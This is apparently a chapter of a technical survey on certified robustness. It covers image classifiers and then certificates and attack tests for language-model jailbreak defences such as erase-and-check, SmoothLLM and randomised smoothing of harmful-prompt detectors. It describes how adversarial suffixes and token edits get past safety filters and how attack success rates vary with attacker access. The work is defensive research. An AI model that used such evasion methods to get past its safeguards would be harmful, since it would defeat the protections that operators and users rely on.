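If a network has a certified accuracy of 65% on 10,000 test inputs that played no part in choosing it, then with 95% confidence its expected accuracy is at least 63.8% under every attack within the certified radius. The 1.2-point difference allows for sampling error. Accuracy under attack can't support the same conclusion, because it covers only the attacks that someone ran.

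This answers the objection for a whole population of inputs. It does not tell an operator whether a particular prediction is right.

### Certificates at prediction time

An operator can run the certifier on each incoming input, without knowing its true label, and let the system answer only if the certifier succeeds. Suppose the system certifies an input x at radius ε, and an attacker made x by changing an original input x₀ by at most ε. Then x₀ lies inside the certified ball around x, so the model gives the same answer at x₀ and the attack has not changed it.

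Mangal and colleagues conclude that such an x is not an adversarial example. Cullen and colleagues agree that the prediction cannot change if the attacker stays within the certified distance, but the two papers differ on how far to rely on the attacker's limit. For example, the two-neuron network with c = 1.5 gives the wrong answer at x = 3, with a certified radius of 1.5. If the attacker can move an input by at most 1, the original was between 2 and 4, where the network gives the same answer. If the original was x = 0, the attacker moved it by 3, which is more than the certified radius, so the certificate offers no protection.

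If the attacker respects the limit and true labels don't change within it, any wrong answer that passes the check was already wrong before the attack. So the attacker cannot raise the share of such answers above the clean error rate. For the medium-sized BRONet, the Lipschitz network from an earlier section, that rate is 18.9% on CIFAR-10.

The attacker can still cause abstentions by moving an input closer to the decision boundary until the check fails. Mangal and colleagues warn that attackers can use this to make a system less useful. Cullen and colleagues, by contrast, consider a missing certificate the only reliable information that a certification method provides. A missing certificate is a good reason for caution but weak evidence of an attack, because the check also fails when the bounds are loose or the input naturally lies near the boundary.

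A Lipschitz certificate limits how many abstentions an attacker can cause. A change of size ε reduces the certified radius by at most ε, so an input certified at 2ε still passes a check at ε afterwards. BRONet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 69.9% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and 55.3% at 72/255. With a check at 36/255, it would therefore answer correctly on 69.9% of the unaltered images and on at least 55.3% under any attack of that size.

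Running an attack on the incoming input cannot replace the certificate. If the attack finds no other prediction nearby, it may have missed the original input. Someone who knows which attack the operator runs can also choose an altered input on which it fails. If the attack finds another prediction, the input may still be unaltered, because many ordinary images have adversarial examples close by.

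Prediction-time certificates have to be fast, and Mangal and colleagues consider only Lipschitz methods fast enough. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) tests this on networks that assign a class to every pixel of an image. The paper's Lipschitz network took about 0.1 seconds to process and certify a street scene of 1024 × 1024 pixels, while randomised smoothing took about 60 seconds. The table gives the share of pixels with a correct, certified class.

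| ℓ2 radius | Lipschitz network | Smoothing, 60 noisy copies | Smoothing, more copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81.80% | 53.48% | 83.13% (80 copies) |
| 0.17 | 77.34% | 38.91% | 84.84% (120 copies) |

For cases without labels, Massena and colleagues certify how many pixels keep their predicted class. Each pixel has its own certified radius, and changing several pixels' classes at once requires a larger change to the input. They sort the pixels by radius, smallest first, and add up the squared radii until the sum exceeds ε². For example, suppose ε = 0.1, so ε² = 0.01, and four pixels have radii of 0.05, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.2. The first two squares add up to 0.0061 and the first three to 0.0125, so at most two of the four pixels can change class.

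Real-time certification is possible for such images, but the guarantees are still weak. An image of this size has about 3.1 million colour values, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 covers an ℓ∞ radius of only about one seventieth of a step on the 256-level scale. In another test, on images from inside the bowel, the certificate at radius 0.1 guaranteed only that the network would miss at most 61.2% of the pixels showing polyps.

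### Attackers outside the ball

Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy both assume that the attacker stays within the perturbation set. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that research on small perturbations has mostly ignored what real attackers can do. They distinguish five kinds of freedom:

- **Indistinguishable change.** People must not be able to tell the altered input from the original.
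- **Content-preserving change.** The attacker can make obvious changes as long as the content survives. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen to evade a copyright filter, and the viewers won't mind.
- **Non-suspicious input.** The attacker can submit anything that seems genuine, such as an advertisement that secretly triggers a voice assistant.
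- **Content-constrained input.** The attacker can submit anything that serves a purpose, such as malware that still works.
- **Unconstrained input.** The attacker can submit anything at all.

Even a slight shift of an image, which few people would notice, can fall outside a small norm ball. In a 28 × 28 image of a vertical edge between black and white, shifting the picture by one pixel changes 28 pixels by the full range of 1. The ℓ∞ distance is 1, while the largest ℓ∞ radius in the MNIST comparisons above was 0.4. The ℓ2 distance is √28, or about 5.3. Edits to text don't fit into a norm ball either.

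Gilmer and colleagues also ask where the attacker's original input comes from. Both accuracy figures apply to an attacker who must start from a typical test input. An attacker who can choose the starting point can submit an input that the model already gets wrong. BRONet misclassifies almost one in five unmodified CIFAR-10 test images.

Gilmer and colleagues describe their scenarios as sketches and do not measure how common each type of attack is. But they report that pirates already use cropping and refilming, which is enough to show that a norm-based certificate would not secure a copyright filter.

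Mangal and colleagues reply that robustness in small norm balls is a minimum requirement. An attacker who can make any content-preserving change to a digital image can also make tiny ones, so a model that fails under tiny changes also fails against this attacker. The argument is weaker for an attacker who can only put a sticker on a road sign and cannot control individual pixels. Even where the argument holds, a system can meet this requirement and still be insecure.

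### When the ball is too large

A norm ball can also contain inputs whose correct label differs from that of the original input. The theorem's assumption about true labels then fails, and a robust model misclassifies those inputs because it keeps its prediction. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* described such inputs in 2019, and Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) used them against a certified MNIST classifier in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

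The classifier had a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues generated 100 altered digits within this radius automatically, using the most similar images of other digits as a guide, and made 50 more by hand. They asked 40 people to label the images. At least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the handmade ones.

The certified classifier kept the original label for 96 of the 100 automatic examples, as expected from its certificates. But it agreed with the human labels on only 63% of the automatic examples and 12% of the handmade ones. Both figures are below the 87% that the theorem would guarantee if the true labels had stayed the same. The proof of robustness was correct, but the radius was too large for the task because changes within it could alter the true label.

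Training for robustness can make a network more likely to miss changes that people notice. When automatically generated changes within radius 0.3 made people see a new digit, an ordinary network agreed with them 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that radius never agreed.

A dataset can satisfy the theorem's separation condition and still have this problem. Mangal and colleagues say that inputs from different classes are far enough apart in standard datasets, but people also recognise digits in images outside those datasets. The usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 is probably safer. Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255, about three times that radius, reliably fooled human labellers.

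Replacing the norm with a better measure of similarity is difficult. Tramèr and colleagues consider an ideal distance, under which every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With it and one labelled example of each class, anyone could classify a new input correctly by finding the nearest example.

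Mangal and colleagues argue that nobody can formally specify similarity in general. A second neural network could judge it, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. Mangal and colleagues defend norm balls partly because a verifier needs a precise definition of similarity.

### Certificates for rotations and patches

Some changes outside small norm balls have a precise definition. A rotation, for example, is defined by its angle. Mangal and colleagues point out that researchers have adapted norm-based methods to such changes by limiting the angle instead of the pixel values.

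Franco and colleagues used DeepG for this, a tool that computes linear limits on each pixel's value that hold for the whole range of angles. A verifier then passes these limits through the network. Suppose a pixel's value rises from 0.2 at −5° to 0.6 at 5° and stays within 0.05 of the straight line between those values. At angle θ, its value then lies between 0.35 + 0.04θ and 0.45 + 0.04θ. These limits are much tighter than a fixed range from 0.15 to 0.65, and they preserve the fact that all the pixels depend on the same angle.

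They certified rotations, shearing and scaling on 1,000 traffic-sign images, with rotations of up to 5° in either direction. Shearing and scaling were harder to certify than rotation. Computing the limits took so long that they could test only a few ranges for each kind of change.

A voting scheme can provide a certificate against a patch, such as a sticker that an attacker can place anywhere and fill with any pattern. The system classifies many narrow vertical bands of the image separately and returns the most common answer. Suppose the image is 224 pixels wide and a 20-pixel band starts at every column, wrapping around at the edge. A patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most 32 + 20 − 1 = 51 of the 224 bands. Each touched band can move one vote from the leading class to a rival, which cuts the lead by two, so the lead can shrink by at most 102 votes. If the leading class is ahead by more than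 102, no patch of this width can change the answer.

These certificates address part of the objection by Gilmer and colleagues, because they cover changes an attacker could make in the physical world. But each certificate covers only the changes in its definition. A certificate for rotations of up to 5° does not apply at 6°, or when the attacker also adds a sticker. Nobody has a complete list of the free-form changes that leave an image's content intact.

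### New data

A sound certificate guarantees a stable prediction around its input wherever that input came from, so it holds for a foggy photograph as well as a clear one. But certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are averages over a test set, so they may not apply to inputs from another source. Suppose certified accuracy is 65% on the original source and a tenth of the inputs now come from a new one. Certified accuracy on the mixture could be as low as 0.9 × 65%, or 58.5%, if no new input is both correctly classified and certified. A better estimate requires labeling and certifying a sample from the new source.

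Franco and colleagues measured how changes to the images affect certificates. They calculated the probability that a correctly classified image has a larger certified ℓ∞ radius than a misclassified one. At 50%, the radius is no better than chance at identifying mistakes. The table gives this probability and the accuracy for two convolutional networks trained on traffic signs.

| Test images | Ordinary training: accuracy | Radius picks the correct image | Adversarial training: accuracy | Radius picks the correct image |
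|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92.7% | 85.7% | 90.8% | 87.7% |
| Blurred | 91.7% | 79.7% | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Rotated by up to 30° | 63.8% | 69.0% | 71.9% | 77.2% |
| Scaled by 0.1 to 1 | 38.6% | 50.9% | 38.6% | 54.4% |

The certified radius becomes less useful for spotting mistakes as mistakes become more common. On the scaled images, it is almost useless for this purpose, although each certificate is still valid.

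Mangal and colleagues suggest that robustness in norm balls can improve robustness to other changes. In the table, the adversarially trained network was eight points more accurate than the ordinary one on rotated images, six points less accurate on blurred ones, and equally accurate on scaled ones. Two small networks are too few to settle the question, but these results show that the improvement does not always occur.

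Some new inputs belong to none of the classes, so any class the network predicts is wrong. Franco and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a ReLU network's predictions are certifiable for inputs sufficiently far from the training data. The network becomes a single linear function far enough out in almost any direction, and one class's lead over the others keeps growing with distance. The two-neuron network has a certified radius of 1.5 at x = 3 and 98.5 at x = 100. Images cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data because their pixel values are limited, so the theorem alone does not show that the problem occurs in practice.

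Franco and colleagues found that a network can have larger certified radii on unfamiliar images than on the kind it was trained to classify. They trained one traffic-sign network with outlier exposure, which uses unrelated images to make a network less confident on unfamiliar inputs. When they compared traffic signs with CIFAR-10 photographs, the traffic sign had the larger certified radius only 18.9% of the time. A simple score based on the network's confidence distinguished the two kinds of image correctly 97.9% of the time. They suggest that the training made the network's output flatter on unfamiliar images, which also makes its predictions there more stable.

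A certified traffic-sign classifier can label a photograph of a frog as a traffic sign and attach a valid certificate. Franco and colleagues therefore recommend running a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs alongside the certifier. Other researchers have tried to give such detectors guarantees, but Franco and colleagues consider the results too weak for practical use.

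## Certificates and attack tests for language models

A language model processes text as tokens (words or parts of words). An attacker cannot change a token by a small amount, as they could a pixel value, so researchers define the perturbation set by the number of edits allowed. A free-text answer also has no single correct class, so researchers must first decide what a certificate should prove.

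### Counting edits

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) measures the distance between two texts as the smallest number of single-character replacements, insertions or deletions needed to turn one into the other. At radius k, the perturbation set contains every text within k edits. A simpler measure, the ℓ0 distance, counts the positions at which two texts have different tokens, so it allows only substitutions. Adding "Please" to the front of a question inserts only one word, but it shifts every later token, so the two versions may differ at almost every position.

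A third kind of perturbation set contains every text an attacker can make by adding up to d tokens to a prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an attacker can append 20 tokens in about 10⁹⁴ ways, far too many to test.

None of these limits measures what a reader would notice. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that someone trying to get past a model's safeguards has no reason to hide the changes.

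### Choosing the property

Most of this research concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce harmful content it would normally refuse. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, describe three properties one could certify: a safety detector still flags a harmful prompt after an attacker edits it, the model does not begin its answer with "sure", or a judge rates the whole answer safe. The last is closest to what people want from a safe model, but Chen and colleagues expect it to be hard to certify in practice, so they certify the detector.

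Bound propagation is little help for language models because they have billions of parameters, while the vision transformers it certified had at most 76,000. The main certificates for prompts instead come from running the model or detector on many altered copies of the prompt.

### Erase-and-check

The procedure by Kumar and colleagues needs a safety filter, a program that labels a text harmful or safe. Against text added at the end of a prompt, it works as follows:

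1. Run the filter on the prompt as received.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter again, then delete the last two, and so on up to d.
3. Flag the prompt if the filter flagged any of these versions.

Suppose the filter flags a harmful prompt P, and an attacker appends at most d tokens to it. One of the shortened versions is then exactly P, which the filter flags, so the procedure flags the altered prompt whatever the added tokens were. The procedure's detection rate on altered prompts is therefore at least the filter's rate on the unaltered ones. If the filter is random and flags P with probability p, the procedure flags the altered prompt with probability at least p.

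Measuring the certified detection rate therefore requires only running the filter on unaltered harmful prompts, without an attack or a verifier. With Llama 2 as the filter, the rate was 92% on the 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench, a standard collection. With DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task, it was 100% on 120 test prompts, which implies with 95% confidence that the rate on similar prompts is at least 97.5%. Without erase-and-check, an attack that added 12 tokens reduced the DistilBERT filter's detection rate to zero.

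These percentages are the same for every d, but a larger d requires more checks. The table shows the number of versions of a 40-token prompt, including the prompt as received.

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Growth | Up to 6 tokens | Up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | d | 7 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | nd | 226 | 611 |
| Scattered anywhere | nᵈ | 4.6 million | about 620 billion |

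Here n is the length of the prompt as received. With DistilBERT on one graphics processor, checking for a block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt, and checking for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds.

### False alarms

Each extra check is another chance to flag a harmless prompt. If every check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 21 checks would flag 2% of harmless prompts and 611 checks would flag 46%. Real checks are far from independent because the versions share most of their text. When Kumar and colleagues allowed for a block of up to 30 tokens, DistilBERT still labelled 98.3% of the safe test prompts correctly, probably because its training data included shortened safe prompts. Llama 2 labelled 97% correctly for suffixes of up to 20 tokens, but its accuracy fell faster for blocks, which Kumar and colleagues tested only up to 12 tokens.

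These results may not hold for long prompts. DistilBERT's running time hardly rose when the maximum block length grew from 10 to 30 tokens, which suggests that most of the safe prompts were too short to contain many long blocks.

Some false alarms are unavoidable. "How do I kill someone in a video game?" is harmless, but deleting the end leaves "How do I kill someone". If the filter flags the shorter question, the procedure must also flag the longer one to keep its guarantee. The perturbation set includes inputs for which the protected answer is wrong, just as some norm balls contain images of a different digit.

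A filter that flags everything would have a certified detection rate of 100%, so the rate means little without the false-alarm rate. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request, or a harmful request that the filter misses even without an attack.

Kumar and colleagues also tested a faster version that checks only a random sample of the shortened prompts and has no certificate. When it checked 30% of them, it detected over 90% of attacked prompts. The attack targeted the filter alone, so an adaptive attack on the whole procedure might lower this detection rate.

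### Smoothing that assumes a fragile attack

SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, randomly changes some of the characters in several copies of a prompt, runs the model on each copy and takes a majority vote on whether the answers are jailbreaks. Its certificate, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states formally, assumes that the attacker's added text is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails whenever at least k of its characters change. The rest of the proof calculates how often the random changes alter at least k of those characters in a copy.

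The assumption is about the attack, so a defender can't check it for attacks that nobody has seen yet. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested it on Llama 2 and Vicuna, each with seven billion parameters. The success rate fell gradually as more characters changed, instead of dropping to zero. For one attack on Llama 2, their fitted curve was

success rate = 0.292 × exp(−0.376k) + 0.013,

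which never falls below 1.3%.

They therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once k characters have changed. On this curve, changing k = 6 characters is enough to reduce the attack's success probability to ε = 0.05. In their example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them added by the attacker, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters in each copy. Each copy then resists the attack with probability at least 0.93, and a vote over ten copies resists it more than 99.9% of the time.

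However, the curve is an average over many attack prompts. If one attack prompt in twenty still worked after every change and the rest failed after any change, the average would also be 5%, but no number of copies would stop that one prompt. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that the curve may not apply to other attacks or models. The result is an estimate, like the CLEVER score for images, and not a lower bound.

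### Smoothing without that assumption

*CERT-ED* (2024) certifies text classifiers by deleting tokens at random from many copies of the input and taking a vote over the copies. If each token is deleted with probability 0.9 and an attacker replaces three, all three are deleted from 0.9³, or 72.9%, of the copies. The attack has no effect on those copies, so the leading class can lose at most 27.1% of the vote. In a two-class vote, the answer is safe if that class started with more than 77.1%. *CERT-ED* also proves that substitutions are the worst case, so the same certificate covers any three insertions, deletions or substitutions.

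Chen and colleagues apply similar reasoning to detectors of harmful prompts. In one version, they mask each token with probability β. If a share p of the noisy copies is flagged before the attack, then after d substitutions the share is at least

p − (1 − βᵈ).

With β = 0.1, a single substitution could remove 90% of the flags, so a majority vote would certify nothing. Chen and colleagues instead flag a prompt if the share of flagged copies exceeds 0.000046, about one in 22,000. Even if all one million copies are flagged, this threshold certifies at most four substitutions.

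The table gives the average number of substitutions certified on 50 AdvBench prompts.

| Model used as detector | Masked tokens | Random replacement tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

These radii are small partly because the prompts are short. The researchers estimated that about three substitutions are enough to remove the harmful meaning, so an ideal detector would have an average radius of 2.12. When they repeated each prompt five times, the estimated ideal average rose to 14.60, but the best certified average for Llama-3-8B was 6.84.

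The results depend heavily on the low threshold. In six representative configurations, raising it to 0.1 reduced the average certified radius to zero. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using harmless prompts but did not measure the false-alarm rate on a separate set of them. As with smoothed image classifiers, a deployed system can only estimate the share of flagged copies. If an attack lowered that share to the threshold, a system testing 1,000 copies would have only a 4.5% chance of detecting a flagged one. Raising that chance to 95% would require about 65,000 copies.

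For attacks that append text, Chen and colleagues left the first ten tokens unchanged and smoothed everything after them, including added padding. When the smoothing used random replacement tokens, the Llama-3-8B detector had an average certified radius of 6.41 substitutions. This is not directly comparable with erase-and-check's 20 added tokens, because the two certificates cover different sets of perturbations.

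### Certification results from 2026

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide random tokens in the user's text and take a vote on whether Llama 3 refuses. They report that this cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless prompts.

A more serious problem is that their certificate's condition is too weak. It requires the winning side's lead to exceed 1 − 2P, where P is the probability that a copy contains none of the altered tokens. The threshold should be 2 − 2P, since each altered copy can move a vote from one side to the other. Suppose a prompt has ten tokens, each copy shows a different one, and six copies lead to a refusal, giving a lead of 0.2. For five altered tokens, P is 0.5, so the condition requires only a positive lead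 and certifies the prompt. But altering two of the tokens shown in those six copies is enough to reverse the majority. The certified radii are therefore unreliable, though this doesn't affect the measured attack results.

Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, study whole conversations and test six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a model stays safe with probability at least 0.95 in every turn, it stays safe for ten turns with probability at least 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. They try to improve this bound by replacing the worst-case probability that a turn is safe with β, the worst-case probability that a turn is safe and also keeps most of the safety margin. This can't improve the bound, because adding a second condition can't make β higher than the worst-case probability of safety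 alone. They also estimate these worst-case probabilities by sampling, which can miss the worst case.

Other researchers prove different properties:

- Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, argue that small balls around a text have no useful meaning. They instead define regions around the internal representations of known harmful prompts, and verify whether a classifier flags everything inside. For all three classifiers they trained (based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B), every box-shaped region contained points that the classifier missed, despite high test scores. Some of these points may not correspond to any real text.
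- *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) proves a lower bound on the probability that a model answers one fixed prompt harmfully. A high bound would prove the model unsafe on that prompt, but a low one would not prove it safe.
- *C-SafeGen* (2026) gives a high-confidence upper bound on the risk of unsafe output for a given way of generating text. A guardrail model decides what counts as unsafe, so the bound inherits its mistakes.

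None of these results covers a frontier model's full behaviour. The most capable models tested, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024. Chen and colleagues say that their guarantees do not cover a whole deployed system, nor do they cover insertions or deletions.

### What attack success rates depend on

Attack tests usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. This rate depends on the attacker's access and effort. Chen and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B behind a filter for unnatural text. It refused all 50 harmful prompts when the attacker had no access to the filter, and none when the attacker could optimise against the whole system. In another test with full access, a longer search raised the success rate from 88.0% to 99.3%.

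Randomised defences still refused 62% to 88% of prompts under the same strong attack. Chen and colleagues think these figures greatly overstate robustness, because randomness makes failures harder for the attack to find but doesn't remove them, as was the case with image classifiers.

The result of an attack test also depends on the number of attempts, because a language model's output is often partly random. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts.

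A reported success also needs checking, because it depends on how the answer was judged to be harmful. Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a fixed list of refusal phrases. Under that rule, harmless nonsense can count as a success, and an answer that apologises and then complies can count as a refusal.

### Comparing the two bounds

As with image classifiers, the certified rate cannot exceed the rate measured under attack if both concern the same system, property, prompts and edits. For example, erase-and-check with DistilBERT certifies detection of all 120 harmful test prompts with up to d added tokens, so the detection rate on those prompts is also 100% under any attack within that limit.

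Many published pairs don't meet these conditions. Liu and colleagues certify small character edits but also test attacks that change the meaning of a conversation. Those attacks lie outside the certified set, so their results can't refute the certified bound or measure how loose it is. The models stayed safe under them 19 to 30 percentage points more often than the bound, which the researchers take as confirmation that it holds.

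The attack test and the certificate from Chen and colleagues also apply to different systems. With random replacement tokens, Llama-3-8B refused 82% of harmful prompts under an attack that appended 20 tokens. The certificate, an average of 1.54 substitutions, applies to a detector built from the same model. The 82% is therefore not an upper bound on what the certificate measures, and no gap can be calculated from the two figures.
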